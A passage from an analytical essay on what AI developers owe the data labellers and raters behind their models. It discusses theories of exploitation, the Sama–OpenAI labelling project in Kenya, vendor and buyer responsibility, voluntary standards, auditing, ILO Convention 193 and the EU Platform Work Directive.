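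Critics of the claim have to explain how dealing with someone can create duties that ignoring her would not. Zwolinski doubts that it can, and asks why a company with no duty to help a stranger should have a duty to help her more once it has helped her a little.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, agrees that some rules of this kind are absurd, such as a rule that nobody has to give to charity but anyone who gives must give at least 10% of their income. Concern for the poor can't be a reason to give nothing instead of 5%. He argues that wages are different because the employer and the worker create a benefit together, rather than one simply helping the other. How they should divide that benefit is a question of fairness that wouldn't arise if they had never met.

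In a 2012 article, Powell and Zwolinski replied that a worker can waive any such duty. If the employer won't hire her on fair terms, she would rather have an unfair job than none. Faraci compares this to a debt. If someone owes you $100 and offers $50, you may accept because you have no way to get more, but they still owe you the rest.

Faraci concludes that an employer can be wrong to offer an unfair wage even when outsiders would be wrong to stop it. Both can be true because the employer can offer a fair wage, whereas the outsiders in his example can only leave the job as it is or destroy it. This seems the best response to the puzzle because it lets us accept most of what Zwolinski says about bans and boycotts without conceding that a worker's agreement makes her pay fair.

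Zwolinski aimed his 2007 argument mainly at outsiders. He denied that low wages by themselves wrong anyone, but he didn't claim that consent makes everything an employer does permissible. He thought managers had the strongest reasons to improve conditions, followed by the multinationals they supply.

### What would make the pay unfair?

If fairness matters, we need to define a fair wage. Philosophers define it in very different ways, and their definitions would require different things of a developer.

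Wertheimer argued that a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfairly priced. He discussed a real case in which a tug's master demanded £1,000 for a rope to save a ship in distress. The ship's master agreed, and was much better off than if he had not been rescued, but he later sued and got £800 back. For Wertheimer, a fair price is what people would agree on in a competitive market where neither side exploits the other's ignorance or desperation. By that standard, a developer would have to pay labellers what they could get if they understood the material and several buyers wanted their work.

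One objection to Wertheimer's test is that it is too lenient. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that the philosopher Ruth Sample found it conservative. If thousands of graduates compete for a few hundred jobs, even a competitive wage may be too low to live on. Sama's pay might still fail the test, though, because labellers who understood the risk to their health would probably have demanded more.

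**Disregard for basic needs.** Sample thinks an employer fails to respect a worker as a person if it treats her unmet needs as a chance to make money. On this view, a developer would have to make sure raters earn roughly a living wage. But meeting someone's needs and paying her fairly are different. A rich man can get an unfairly low price for his yacht, and two poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs.

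It is also unclear how much one buyer owes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder and surely doesn't have to pay enough to support her for a year. The same problem arises with a rater who works an hour a week on each of several platforms. Sample's view applies much better to Sama's full-time labellers. Zwolinski objects that ignoring a poor person shows her no more respect than underpaying her, and this is hard to deny.

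**Duties created by the relationship.** Jeremy Snyder also starts from basic needs but puts more weight on the employment relationship. We all have some duty to help people in need, and we can usually choose whom to help. An employer has less choice about whether to help its own workers, because they depend on it for a living. On this view, an employer of full-time raters owes them enough to live on, as far as it can afford to.

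Such a duty gives developers a reason to avoid a direct relationship with raters. OpenAI could say that it only bought a service from Sama, which employed the workers. A developer that used an anonymous platform could claim an even weaker relationship with its raters. The duty in Snyder's account would therefore have to depend on how much a developer relies on and controls people's work, as well as on who signs their contracts.

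**Domination.** Nicholas Vrousalis argues that it is wrong to use power over someone to enrich oneself, whether or not the price is fair. On this view, a developer that raised wages would still have to limit its own and the vendor's power over workers, for example through secure contracts, a real right to refuse tasks, and a way to complain without losing work.

Richard Arneson objects that people profit from each other's needs all the time. A sandwich seller makes money from a customer's hunger, and that isn't wrong if the price is fair. This is a good objection to treating every use of power as exploitation. It is weaker when a worker depends on one employer for next month's rent, because she can't leave as easily as a customer can.

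**Background injustice.** Iris Marion Young focused on the rules and institutions that leave people with few good options, rather than on individual employers. For Kenyan raters, these might include weak labour protections and immigration laws that stop them from moving to where wages are higher. Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a system shares responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. On this view, a developer would have to work with other buyers, governments and workers' groups to improve raters' options, and raising its own rates would not be enough.

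Because Young spreads responsibility so widely, her account doesn't easily explain why OpenAI or Sama should face more criticism than the people who use ChatGPT. Someone can also profit from an injustice without exploiting anyone. Zwolinski points out that if an arsonist burns down a house, a builder who charges the normal price to replace it has done nothing wrong. Background injustice may explain why a worker accepts a low wage, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular employer has wronged her.

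### Did the Kenyan workers gain?

The best evidence that Sama's workers gained from the job is that some of them objected when the project ended, because it had helped support their families. Their objection is more informative than their decision to take the job, since by then they had been reading the material for up to about three months and knew much more about the work.

But the workers probably gained less than their whole wage. Most of them moved to other Sama projects when this one ended. If they could have worked on those projects from the start, most of what they gained by labelling for OpenAI was the bonus for explicit content, and a lasting illness could easily have outweighed that.

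The workers who lost their jobs when the project ended may have had no income without the work, so they had more to gain from it. The exchange may therefore have benefited some people and harmed others. It may also have failed the condition that nobody else suffers, since Mophat Okinyi said the work also harmed his family.

The wages alone don't settle the question. Unlike Nike's factory workers, junior labellers at Sama took home slightly less than a comparable legal minimum, so the job may not have paid better than others in the city.

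### Was their consent good enough?

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people validly consent in many standard cases of exploitation, and that these cases are therefore not wrong. The hardest case for critics, as Noema describes it, is a worker who accepts the best job available to her with at least adequate knowledge of what it involves.

The Kenyan case probably falls short of that, if the petitioners were right that their contracts had not adequately described the job.

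Zwolinski replies to the point about ignorance that some workers do understand what they are agreeing to, and that the remedy for the rest is better information rather than a ban. This is sensible advice for a government, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have informed its workers and didn't.

By February 2022 the labellers knew what the work was like, so their consent depended more on whether they could refuse it. OpenAI believed they could, but the labellers' commission was based partly on speed, so they could have lost money by skipping passages.

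The support workers received also matters, because someone who agrees to read disturbing text with proper support has not agreed to read it without that support. One worker told TIME that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling, though Sama says individual sessions were available. If the worker is right, Sama withheld support its staff were entitled to.

Even Zwolinski could accept this complaint. He thinks an employer can exploit people by violating their rights, for instance through physical or emotional abuse, even if low wages alone aren't exploitation. The case against Sama's treatment of its workers is stronger than the case against the $1.32 an hour by itself, because it doesn't depend on any disputed theory of a fair wage.

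### Would higher wages have destroyed the jobs?

Defenders of low-paid work often warn that higher wages would leave the workers worse off, because companies might hire fewer people or move to another country. The economist Benjamin Powell adds in *In Reply To Sweatshop Sophistries* that wages and working conditions are linked, so it is a mistake to assess one without the other. A vendor that had to pay more might save money by cutting counselling or raising quotas.

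At Sama, another $2 an hour would have more than doubled a junior labeller's take-home pay. It would have added 16% to OpenAI's hourly rate of $12.50, before payroll costs. The table shows what could have happened under the original contracts, assuming every labeller started on $1.32 an hour and paid no tax on the increase.

| Response to a $2 rise | OpenAI pays Sama | Hours of work | Labellers' combined pay |
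|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | $200,000 | 16,000 | $21,100 |
| OpenAI pays the extra | $232,000 | 16,000 | $53,100 |
| Sama pays the extra out of its fee | $200,000 | 16,000 | $53,100 |
| OpenAI keeps to its budget and buys fewer hours | $200,000 | 13,800 | $45,800 |
| OpenAI takes the work elsewhere | $0 | 0 | $0 |

If OpenAI had kept to its budget, it would have bought 14% fewer hours, equivalent to about five of the 36 jobs. The remaining workers would have earned two and a half times as much. The labellers as a group would have earned less than they did only if hours had fallen by more than 60%. A fall that large would be likely only if OpenAI had moved most or all of the work elsewhere, which it might have done if another vendor had offered similar quality at the old price.

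These figures show that the rise would have cost OpenAI little, but not that Sama could have paid for it alone. After paying a junior labeller $1.32, Sama had about $11.18 an hour left for tax, managers, offices and everything else, and another $2 would have used up 18% of that. Whether it could have afforded this depends on its profit margin, which it has not disclosed. It might also have had to give raises to people on other projects, who would have noticed that their colleagues were earning more than twice as much. And higher pay might have attracted better-qualified applicants, who could have taken the jobs from the people who needed them most.

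The objection is also much stronger against a law than against a voluntary raise. A government that sets a minimum wage has to predict whether companies will leave, and it may get this wrong. But OpenAI could have chosen to pay the extra $32,000 and keep the work at Sama, so the risk that it would leave was not a reason for it to pay less.

A worker who accepts $1.32 an hour might still support a rule that raised everyone's pay, because her acceptance shows only that she prefers the job to her other options. Suppose five of the 36 workers would lose their jobs under the rule, and nobody knew which five. Each would have roughly a one in seven chance of losing the work and a six in seven chance of earning two and a half times as much. Many people might take that gamble, but none of them could get the higher wage by holding out alone, because somebody else would accept the old one. In reality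 the risk would not be equal, and those most likely to lose their jobs would have good reason to object.

### Do raters deserve a share of the value?

Some raters compare their pay with their project's budget instead of with local wages. Paul, a data worker in a Washington Post investigation quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, knew his project had a big budget. "None of that is trickling down to us," he said.

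Karl Marx gave the best-known version of this complaint, that capitalists exploit workers by paying them less than the value of what they produce and keeping the difference. He relied on the theory that labour is the source of all economic value, which most economists have since abandoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some later economists proposed that an employer exploits a worker if it pays her less than the net value her work adds.

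These two ways of measuring a labeller's contribution could give very different results. OpenAI couldn't have trained its filter without labelled examples, which makes the labellers as a group look very valuable. But the filter might have worked almost as well with 35 labellers as with 36, so each person may have added little. Nobody has published either figure. OpenAI presumably thought an hour of Sama's service was worth at least $12.50, but that service included managers and offices as well as labellers. Powell and Zwolinski make a similar point about a worker paid $1 to make a shoe that sells for $100. Most of the other $99 goes on costs such as materials, transport and advertising, and only a small part is profit.

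People other than labellers also have a claim to the value of models like ChatGPT. The AI ethicist Andrew Strait pointed out, in a comment quoted by TIME, that these models also depend on scraped data, much of it used without consent. OpenAI needed the people who wrote that text, its engineers and its labellers, so no group can claim the product's full value just because its work was necessary.

A share of the profits would also have been a gamble. In early 2022 nobody knew that ChatGPT would succeed, and a labeller with rent to pay would probably have preferred a higher wage. A bonus on top of a decent wage, paid only if the product did well, would have avoided that problem. It could have been cheap for OpenAI. One ten-thousandth of its reported $29 billion valuation in January 2023 would have been $2.9 million, or about $80,000 for each of the 36 workers. This is a good argument that OpenAI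 could have afforded to be generous, but it doesn't show that OpenAI owed the workers this sum.

### Recognition

Researchers who study AI data work often want workers to get recognition as well as money. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Gray and Suri described the hidden people behind services that seem automatic. Miceli and Posada studied data workers in Latin America for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) and argued that task instructions impose the client's view of the world on workers who can't risk challenging it. In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), Muldoon, Graham and Cant called AI an "extraction machine" because it draws on the labour and knowledge of people who get little of the reward.

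*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops where researchers invited journalists and activists to label news stories about violence against women together and discuss what the categories should mean. The researchers treated them as collaborators whose experience mattered, not as interchangeable workers, but found it difficult to acknowledge their labour materially without turning the relationship into a transaction. This is probably harder with activists, who already care about the subject, than with people who label text to pay the rent and would be happy with a transaction on better terms.

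A defender of outsourcing could fairly object that evidence of hidden or unequal work doesn't establish what a fair wage would be, or how many jobs would survive it. This objection is weaker against calls to recognize raters, because crediting them and listening to them costs little and threatens few jobs. For the same reason, recognition is a poor substitute for pay. OpenAI praised the Kenyan workers in 2023, more than a year after Sama had stopped paying them to do the work.

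## What do developers owe to raters they do not employ?

When TIME asked OpenAI about pay and counselling in Nairobi, the company answered that Sama was responsible for both. Sama ran the payroll and provided the counsellors, but OpenAI chose the vendor, agreed the price and decided what sort of text people would read. Such decisions can harm raters even when another company employs them.

### How responsibility passes through a vendor

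The usual standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They aren't law, though many companies say they follow them. They call for human rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and remedying harm to people in its operations and supply chain. A company's responsibility to act on a particular harm depends on how the company was involved.

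| The company's part | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer hires raters directly on MTurk and refuses to pay for good work | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | A developer makes tasks longer at the same price, and the vendor cuts raters' hourly pay | Stop contributing, press the vendor to deal with the rest, and help provide a remedy |
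| It has only a direct link to the harm | A vendor secretly withholds wages despite a fair contract | Press the vendor to stop; helping with a remedy is optional |

A developer has an interest in claiming that it is only directly linked to a harm, since it then owes no remedy. But its purchasing terms can make it a contributor to that harm. The UN human rights office gives the example of a buyer that changes an order at the last minute without allowing more time or money.

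Suppose a developer pays a vendor 10 cents a passage, and each passage takes three minutes to label, so the fee comes to $2 per hour of labelling. If the developer then sends passages that take six minutes at the same price, the fee falls to $1 an hour. The living wage estimate for Lake Naivasha in Kenya works out at about $1.61 an hour for a 45-hour week, which the vendor could no longer pay from the fee even if it kept nothing for itself.

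Deadlines can have a similar effect. If a vendor has enough staff for 1,000 hours of work a week and the developer suddenly wants 1,300, workers may end up doing unpaid overtime. The website Practice Source advises buyers of data work to check that their contract terms, timelines and payment schedules don't push suppliers into cutting corners.

Secrecy makes harm harder to discover and correct. A rater who doesn't know the developer's name can't complain to it, and one who has signed a broad non-disclosure agreement may be afraid to complain to anyone else. A developer that insists on such terms is therefore partly responsible for its own ignorance. A developer that knows about the harm and does little is no better. In 2017 the UN human rights office said, in discussing banks, that a company that fails to act on a continuing harm may eventually count as contributing to it.

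OpenAI's fee of $12.50 an hour was nearly eight times the Naivasha estimate, which left room for much better wages, so the fee doesn't explain the low pay at Sama. The case that OpenAI contributed depends more on the material it sent and its apparent failure to ask what workers received. The risks were known at the time. An OpenAI policy employee and a Sama manager both contributed, as individuals, to *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. They may have had nothing to do with the Nairobi project, but the two companies signed their contracts that same year.

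### The terms that large buyers set

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, SOMO, 2026) maps this market. It links Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 vendors, based on news reports, union statements and company publications. Amazon had the most vendors, with 18. The map probably misses some vendors because it relies on public sources.

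Silva's evidence about bargaining power is fairly strong. A single client sometimes accounts for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client can spread its work over a dozen suppliers. Telus, one of the vendors, has named the loss of major contracts as a business risk and noted that clients may push for lower prices. But Silva doesn't have the contracts, so the investigation can't show that a particular price or deadline was too tight for a vendor to treat its workers properly.

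The most troubling case is Appen, a vendor whose American raters worked on Google's models. They won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising. A year later, in 2024, Google announced it was ending the contract, which supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen cut costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 direct employees, and nobody has reported how many contractors lost work. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers for efficiency. The timing doesn't prove that the rise was the reason, but it could discourage other vendors from raising pay.

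Workers can also lose their jobs when a vendor's ownership changes. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google and other customers left. A month later, Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. Whatever the cause of the cuts, an investor that owns nearly half of a vendor has more influence over it than an ordinary customer does, and so has less excuse for ignoring how it treats its workers.

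Buyers examine vendors closely on matters they care about. Amazon screens the labelling firms in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their staff sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it checks labour conditions.

Vendors blame the buyers. *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line*, from Partnership on AI, reports that vendors would love buyers to "have realistic expectations when they set the price and terms of tasks". Vendors have an interest in saying this, but bad terms can hurt buyers too. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked facts in posts for Meta through Appen. They earned about 10 cents a post and had to judge 40 an hour, which left 90 seconds to check a claim about politics or a flood. Some asked ChatGPT for the answers, while others did the work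 and received nothing.

Many of these workers never learn who the client is. Dias cites an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military, with Appen among the suppliers. Raters can't refuse a client on grounds of conscience if nobody tells them who it is.

### What the voluntary standards require

Three sets of rules address much of what developers owe raters they do not employ. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) are for the teams that commission the work. Fairwork scores platforms and vendors. Academic conferences set rules for researchers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is typical in asking authors to describe how they treated crowdworkers.

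| | Partnership on AI | Fairwork, for online platforms | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The local living wage, counting time spent on instructions, training and checking | Payment on time for all completed work, then at least the local minimum wage | At least the minimum wage in the data collector's country |
| Clarity | Instructions tested on workers, with examples of right and wrong answers | Clear contract terms | Authors publish the instructions and the pay |
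| Appeals | A way to contest rejected work | Due process for decisions that affect workers | No specific rule |
| Wellbeing | No specific rule | Steps to reduce health and safety risks | Authors describe the risks and any ethics review |

Partnership on AI also explains how to set a rate per task. The buyer runs a pilot to find how many tasks a person can finish in an hour, including time spent reading and checking, and divides the hourly living wage by that number. At a living wage of KSh 208 an hour and 12 tasks an hour, the rate is about KSh 17.33 per task. If the buyer left out reading time and assumed 15 tasks an hour, it would pay about KSh 13.87 per task, and the rater would earn about KSh 166 an hour, a fifth less than the living wage.

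Under the guidelines, buyers should pay for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud. This rule allows golden questions if raters who fail them lose only a bonus on top of a living wage. It does not allow buyers to refuse all payment to someone who misses the pass mark, since even a perfectly careful rater sometimes does. It also seems to rule out Outlier's practice of paying testers only if they made a chatbot misbehave.

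The five guidelines don't mention disturbing material, which is their biggest gap. A later draft, Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), includes questions for companies about what support they give people exposed to traumatic content, whether suspended workers can appeal, and what they did to remedy any harm they found. But it sets no minimum standard and provides for nobody to check the answers.

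The NeurIPS rule on pay is by far the most generous to raters in poor countries. Under it, an American team would pay raters in Nairobi $7.25 an hour, about eight times what the average woman in WageIndicator's survey earned. However, the rule applies only to papers submitted to the conference, so it doesn't cover a company that buys labels for a product and publishes nothing. Authors who do submit can also answer "no" to a checklist item if they justify it.

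Only Fairwork regularly publishes outside assessments. It awards platforms up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In its 2023 ratings of 15 platforms, the highest score was five out of ten and four platforms scored zero, according to the trade news site Outsource Accelerator. The 752 workers surveyed spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks and averaged $2.15 an hour. If that average includes the unpaid time, they earned about $2.94 for each paid hour.

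Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 vendors on SOMO's map, and all four scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen says it has since introduced rates at least equivalent to the local minimum, while Scale AI calls the assessments "overly subjective in key areas". Scale's objection is partly fair, because Fairwork gives credit only for what it can verify. A vendor may therefore miss a point for lack of evidence rather than for treating workers badly, though it can fix that by providing the evidence.

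### What developers publish about raters

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information. Among the 12 items about acquiring data, one covers how a developer compensates the people behind its five largest sources of human-made data, where those people are, and what labour protections they have. Two others cover what those sources are and what instructions the workers receive.

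The group scores show whether a few companies disclosed their labour practices. IBM met all 12 items, so it disclosed them. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. OpenAI met only one, so it missed at least two of the three items on human-made data. For companies with scores in between, the group score doesn't show which items they met.

| Developer | What it has said about raters | Data-acquisition items met, of 12 |
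|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its supply chain standards apply to every supplier and require safe conditions | 2 |
| Anthropic | It works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces | 3 |
| Google | Google DeepMind has adopted Partnership on AI's guidelines | 4 |
| Meta | It is committed to safe conditions, fair wages and counselling | 4 |
| Microsoft | Its own assessment found risks of low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions | Declined to take part |
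| OpenAI | It shares its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators | 1 |

Anthropic made its commitment in the Claude 4 system card, which also refers to wellness standards in the company's agreements with platforms. Microsoft's admission is in some ways the most useful of these statements, because it identifies actual problems. It also means Microsoft can't claim to be unaware of them.

A high score in the index is not evidence of good treatment, because a developer could earn the labour point by disclosing terrible pay. On some items, Wan and colleagues also credit a developer for saying that a contract prevents disclosure, or for naming another company that holds the information. This is a reasonable way to measure openness, but a secrecy clause can occasionally help a company's score.

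Openness in general appears to have declined. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made many items stricter. But the number of companies that agreed to submit a report also halved, from 14 to seven. Stricter scoring doesn't explain that drop well, because most of the companies that declined had not yet seen a score. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google justifies withholding details of its training datasets partly on security grounds, but publishing an hourly wage or a list of countries seems unlikely to endanger anyone's security.

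The commitments in the table are stated policies, not audited results. An audited result would include, for example, the percentage of a random sample of raters who earned a living wage for all their hours, and the name of the auditor. Partnership on AI says that DeepMind has tested its guidelines and adopted them across the organisation, which is more than most developers have done. But this doesn't show what any rater earned, and DeepMind's policy may not cover the raters that other parts of Google use.

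Some companies may not know what data work they buy. According to CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn't Know About*, the consultancy BSR and Partnership on AI found that good practice was "still nascent". Their first recommendation is that a company's human rights staff find out whether and how the company sources data work.

### Hiring poor workers as a social mission

Impact sourcing means deliberately giving outsourced work to people who have trouble finding jobs. Sama, then called Samasource, was its best-known example. The Next Web (2019) reported that the company guaranteed a living wage, set with help from advocacy groups, and contrasted this with exploitative platforms that paid as little as a dollar an hour. Less than three years later, the lowest-paid labellers on Sama's OpenAI project took home $1.32 an hour.

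The idea behind impact sourcing is sound. If developers are going to buy this work anyway, giving it to someone who would otherwise be unemployed does more good than giving it to someone with three other offers. Hiring the poorest applicants does not require paying them badly, and some of Sama's workers valued their jobs.

People with no other job offers are the least able to refuse a task or report a manager. A vendor whose mission is to hire such people therefore needs more outside checking than others, but its reputation makes buyers feel they can check less. OpenAI seems to have made this mistake with Sama. A vendor with this mission also still depends on its customers. When Sama lost Meta's contract, the people it had set out to help lost their income.

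The promise of jobs can also attract governments. Fairwork (2025) notes that Kenya's president has promised a million jobs through IT services, and that firms like Sama are expected to provide some of them. Workers at several such firms have alleged unfair dismissal, harm to their mental health and conditions associated with forced labour. Counting the jobs created would miss such problems. A better evaluation would compare the pay and health of the people hired with those of similar applicants who weren't, and follow both groups after the contract ended.

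### Raters as collaborators

Participatory annotation gives the people who label data a say in what the labels mean. Gao and colleagues held workshops on news about violence against women that brought together people who worked in English, Spanish and Portuguese, then had them continue labelling in their own time. The group had to limit how much local context it considered, and it worked towards what the researchers call a "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough to label with. The researchers also offered different depths of discussion, because talking about violence is itself a burden.

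This approach suits subjects where outsiders are likely to misread the material. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier project in which community members helped researchers interpret gang-related posts on Twitter, including the emojis. The approach is much too slow for a dataset like Anthropic's 160,000 comparisons, and it relies on people who care about the subject. A company could also use it for "participation-washing", consulting people without giving them any power.

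Ordinary projects could still borrow from it. The Sama worker who asked OpenAI how to classify an ambiguous story had found a flaw in the categories. Raters could spend one paid hour a week discussing such cases with the developer, and be able to get a rule changed. That would take about 2% of a 45-hour week.

### What an outsider would need to check

An auditor testing a promise of a living wage needs both payroll records and time logs, because unpaid hours can bring a rater's effective pay below the promised rate. The auditor should choose the raters at random and publish how many earned less than promised, since an average can hide them. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) suggests that buyers ask vendors how they validate their rates, for instance with a timed run of the task. An auditor could repeat the timed run independently.

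The auditor also needs both the rater's contract and the vendor's. The vendor's contract with the developer would show whether the price and deadlines made decent treatment of raters possible. The rater may be unable to supply hers. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ, reports that many data workers in Africa and Asia lack written terms. Oyange (2026), of the African Content Moderators Union, got around vendors' secrecy by using European data-protection law to obtain contracts and non-disclosure agreements that moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had never received. However, a contract shows only what a company promised, which may differ from what it paid.

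An auditor might learn from interviews, but not from documents, that a supervisor punishes people for skipping upsetting tasks. The auditor would need to choose the interviewees, meet them away from their managers, and have the developer's written assurance that they may discuss pay and conditions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Syria investigate their own workplaces with their colleagues. These workers know what to ask, and their colleagues can trust them more easily than an auditor paid by the vendor, but the colleagues who agree to talk are not a random sample.

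Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* points out that subcontracted workers often have no clear way to report unfair treatment. A complaints channel run by the vendor is of little use for complaints about the vendor, so raters need one that reaches the developer or an independent body. A low number of complaints could mean that conditions are good or that workers are afraid to complain. It is more informative to know how many complaints were upheld, how long they took to resolve, and whether the people who made them still had work six months later.

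The last check is whether the raters received a remedy. If an audit finds that 500 raters were each underpaid by $2 an hour for 100 hours, they are owed $100,000 in total. The developer should cover much of that if its fee to the vendor was too low to fund proper wages, and the vendor should pay if it kept money meant for wages. A developer embarrassed by the finding may be tempted to cancel the contract instead, which would leave the raters without the back pay or the job. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should consider the harm that ending a contract would cause before doing so.

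## What does the law require, and what have raters won by organising?

The UN Guiding Principles are not legally binding on developers. A new international treaty and two European directives would make some of the same duties compulsory, but as of December 2026 they protect very few raters. The treaty is not yet in force, most EU countries missed the deadline for one directive, and the other won't apply until 2029. Raters and moderators have so far relied mainly on employment law, privacy law and their own campaigns.

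### The first treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country's delegation has two votes for its government, one for employers and one for workers. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the United States, home to many of the companies that buy and sell raters' work, voted against the convention.

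The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) binds only states that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the second ratification. The ILO's conference ran out of time to finish a recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

The Convention defines a digital labour platform as a company (or, in some countries, an individual) that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. It covers people who do this work, whether employed or self-employed. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling among the online jobs covered. A government can, however, exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it consults both sides and gives its reasons.

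### A self-employed rater on a platform

Suppose Kenya has ratified the Convention, and a self-employed woman in Nairobi rates chatbot answers through an American platform. The Convention clearly covers her. Kenya would have to ensure that whether she counts as an employee depends mainly on the facts of her work. A contract calling her a freelancer would matter little if the platform set her rates, timed her tasks and could cut off her access.

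Her right to pay is weaker. The platform would have to pay her, in full and on time, whatever the law or her contract requires. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, but governments need only "give consideration" to extending that rule to the self-employed. If her contract offers nothing for entry tests or rejected tasks, the Convention alone doesn't entitle her to pay for them.

The rules on automated decisions could help her more. Before she started, the platform would have to tell her about any software that monitors or evaluates her work. If software made a significant decision against her, she could ask for a written explanation. If the decision withheld money due to her or suspended her account, she could also ask for a review, "as appropriate", and the platform would need "appropriate human involvement" in the process.

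This matters because even a perfectly careful rater sometimes fails a test made of golden questions. Human Rights Watch's survey of platform workers in Texas also suggests that reviews catch real mistakes. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Those cleared were roughly 15% of everyone surveyed, although the workers surveyed were not necessarily raters.

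A platform might refuse to explain a failed test because the explanation would reveal the golden questions, and the Convention requires governments to protect commercially sensitive information. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this protection can't justify withholding what workers need to understand a suspension. He also thinks a proper review requires a person with the power to reverse the decision. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and the Convention's text leaves governments more discretion than his reading does. A sensible compromise would be to tell the rater her score and have a person re-examine the answers she failed on, without publishing the whole test.

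The Convention prohibits suspensions on discriminatory "or otherwise unlawful" grounds. De Stefano reads this as covering arbitrary suspensions too, since many legal systems require people to carry out contracts in good faith. But a rater in a country without such a principle might have no remedy for a suspension that was merely unfair.

The Convention also gives workers a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an "imminent and serious danger" to life or health. De Stefano's examples include an online worker exposed to harmful content. This right may be hard to apply to safety labelling, where harm usually builds up over weeks and a platform could argue that no single passage was dangerous. The Convention's general duty to prevent occupational disease seems a better fit.

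Enforcing any of this against a company in California would be hard. Under the Convention, a worker's terms should "preferably" be governed by the law of the country where the work takes place, taking account of the contract. If the contract sends all disputes to an American court, a rater who is owed $200 is unlikely to bring a case. De Stefano argues that governments can't let such clauses defeat the Convention's separate guarantee of accessible remedies, but raters' protection will depend on the laws those governments pass.

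### An employee of an outsourcing firm

If she works in a Nairobi office for a firm like Sama, on a monthly salary, the Convention doesn't exclude her for being an employee. But it is unclear whether anyone in the chain counts as a digital labour platform.

Her employer might qualify if its software hands out passages, scores her accuracy and calculates her commission, because the firm would then be using automated decisions to organise paid work that a client has requested. The definition doesn't require an app or a freelance contract. But on this reading it would also cover many call centres, which most delegates probably didn't intend when they wrote a treaty on the platform economy. A firm where team leaders, rather than software, hand out the work would be even less likely to qualify.

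The client might be the platform instead, if it is a developer whose own software assigns timed tasks to people employed by several vendors. The vendors would then be intermediaries, which the Convention defines as companies that make a platform worker's labour available, including through a chain of subcontractors. The government would have to decide which duties fell on the vendors and which on the developer. OpenAI's project with Sama is a weaker example, because OpenAI supplied the text and Sama managed the people who read it.

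The Convention therefore probably doesn't cover most conventional outsourcing employees, unless governments apply it more broadly. These workers still have ordinary employee rights, such as protection against unfair dismissal, but they lack a reliable legal way to hold the client responsible. The client often has more money and more control over the contract than their employer does.

### The EU's rules for platforms

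The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It would protect a rater in Milan who works for a Californian platform, but not one in Nairobi who works for a French platform.

For the rater in Milan, the biggest change concerns misclassification, which means treating an employee as self-employed. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her, a court must presume that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Fixed rates, strict time limits and close monitoring would help her case, while choosing her own hours, turning down tasks freely and working for several competitors would weaken it. For contracts already running, the presumption applies only from 2 December 2026, so it won't help her claim wages for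 earlier years.

Several other rights apply even if she is genuinely self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close her account. If an automated system leads the platform to refuse payment for her work, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for review within two weeks. This rule is more useful than the Convention's because it covers work she has performed even when the platform denies that it owes her money. An adversarial tester who received nothing because the chatbot behaved well could at least demand an explanation, though the directive doesn't guarantee payment.

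An outsourcing employee in Lisbon faces the same problem of definition as one in Nairobi would under the Convention. But if a platform uses an outsourcing firm as an intermediary, the firm's workers must get the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly. Countries can do this by making both companies liable, so that a worker can recover what she is owed from either.

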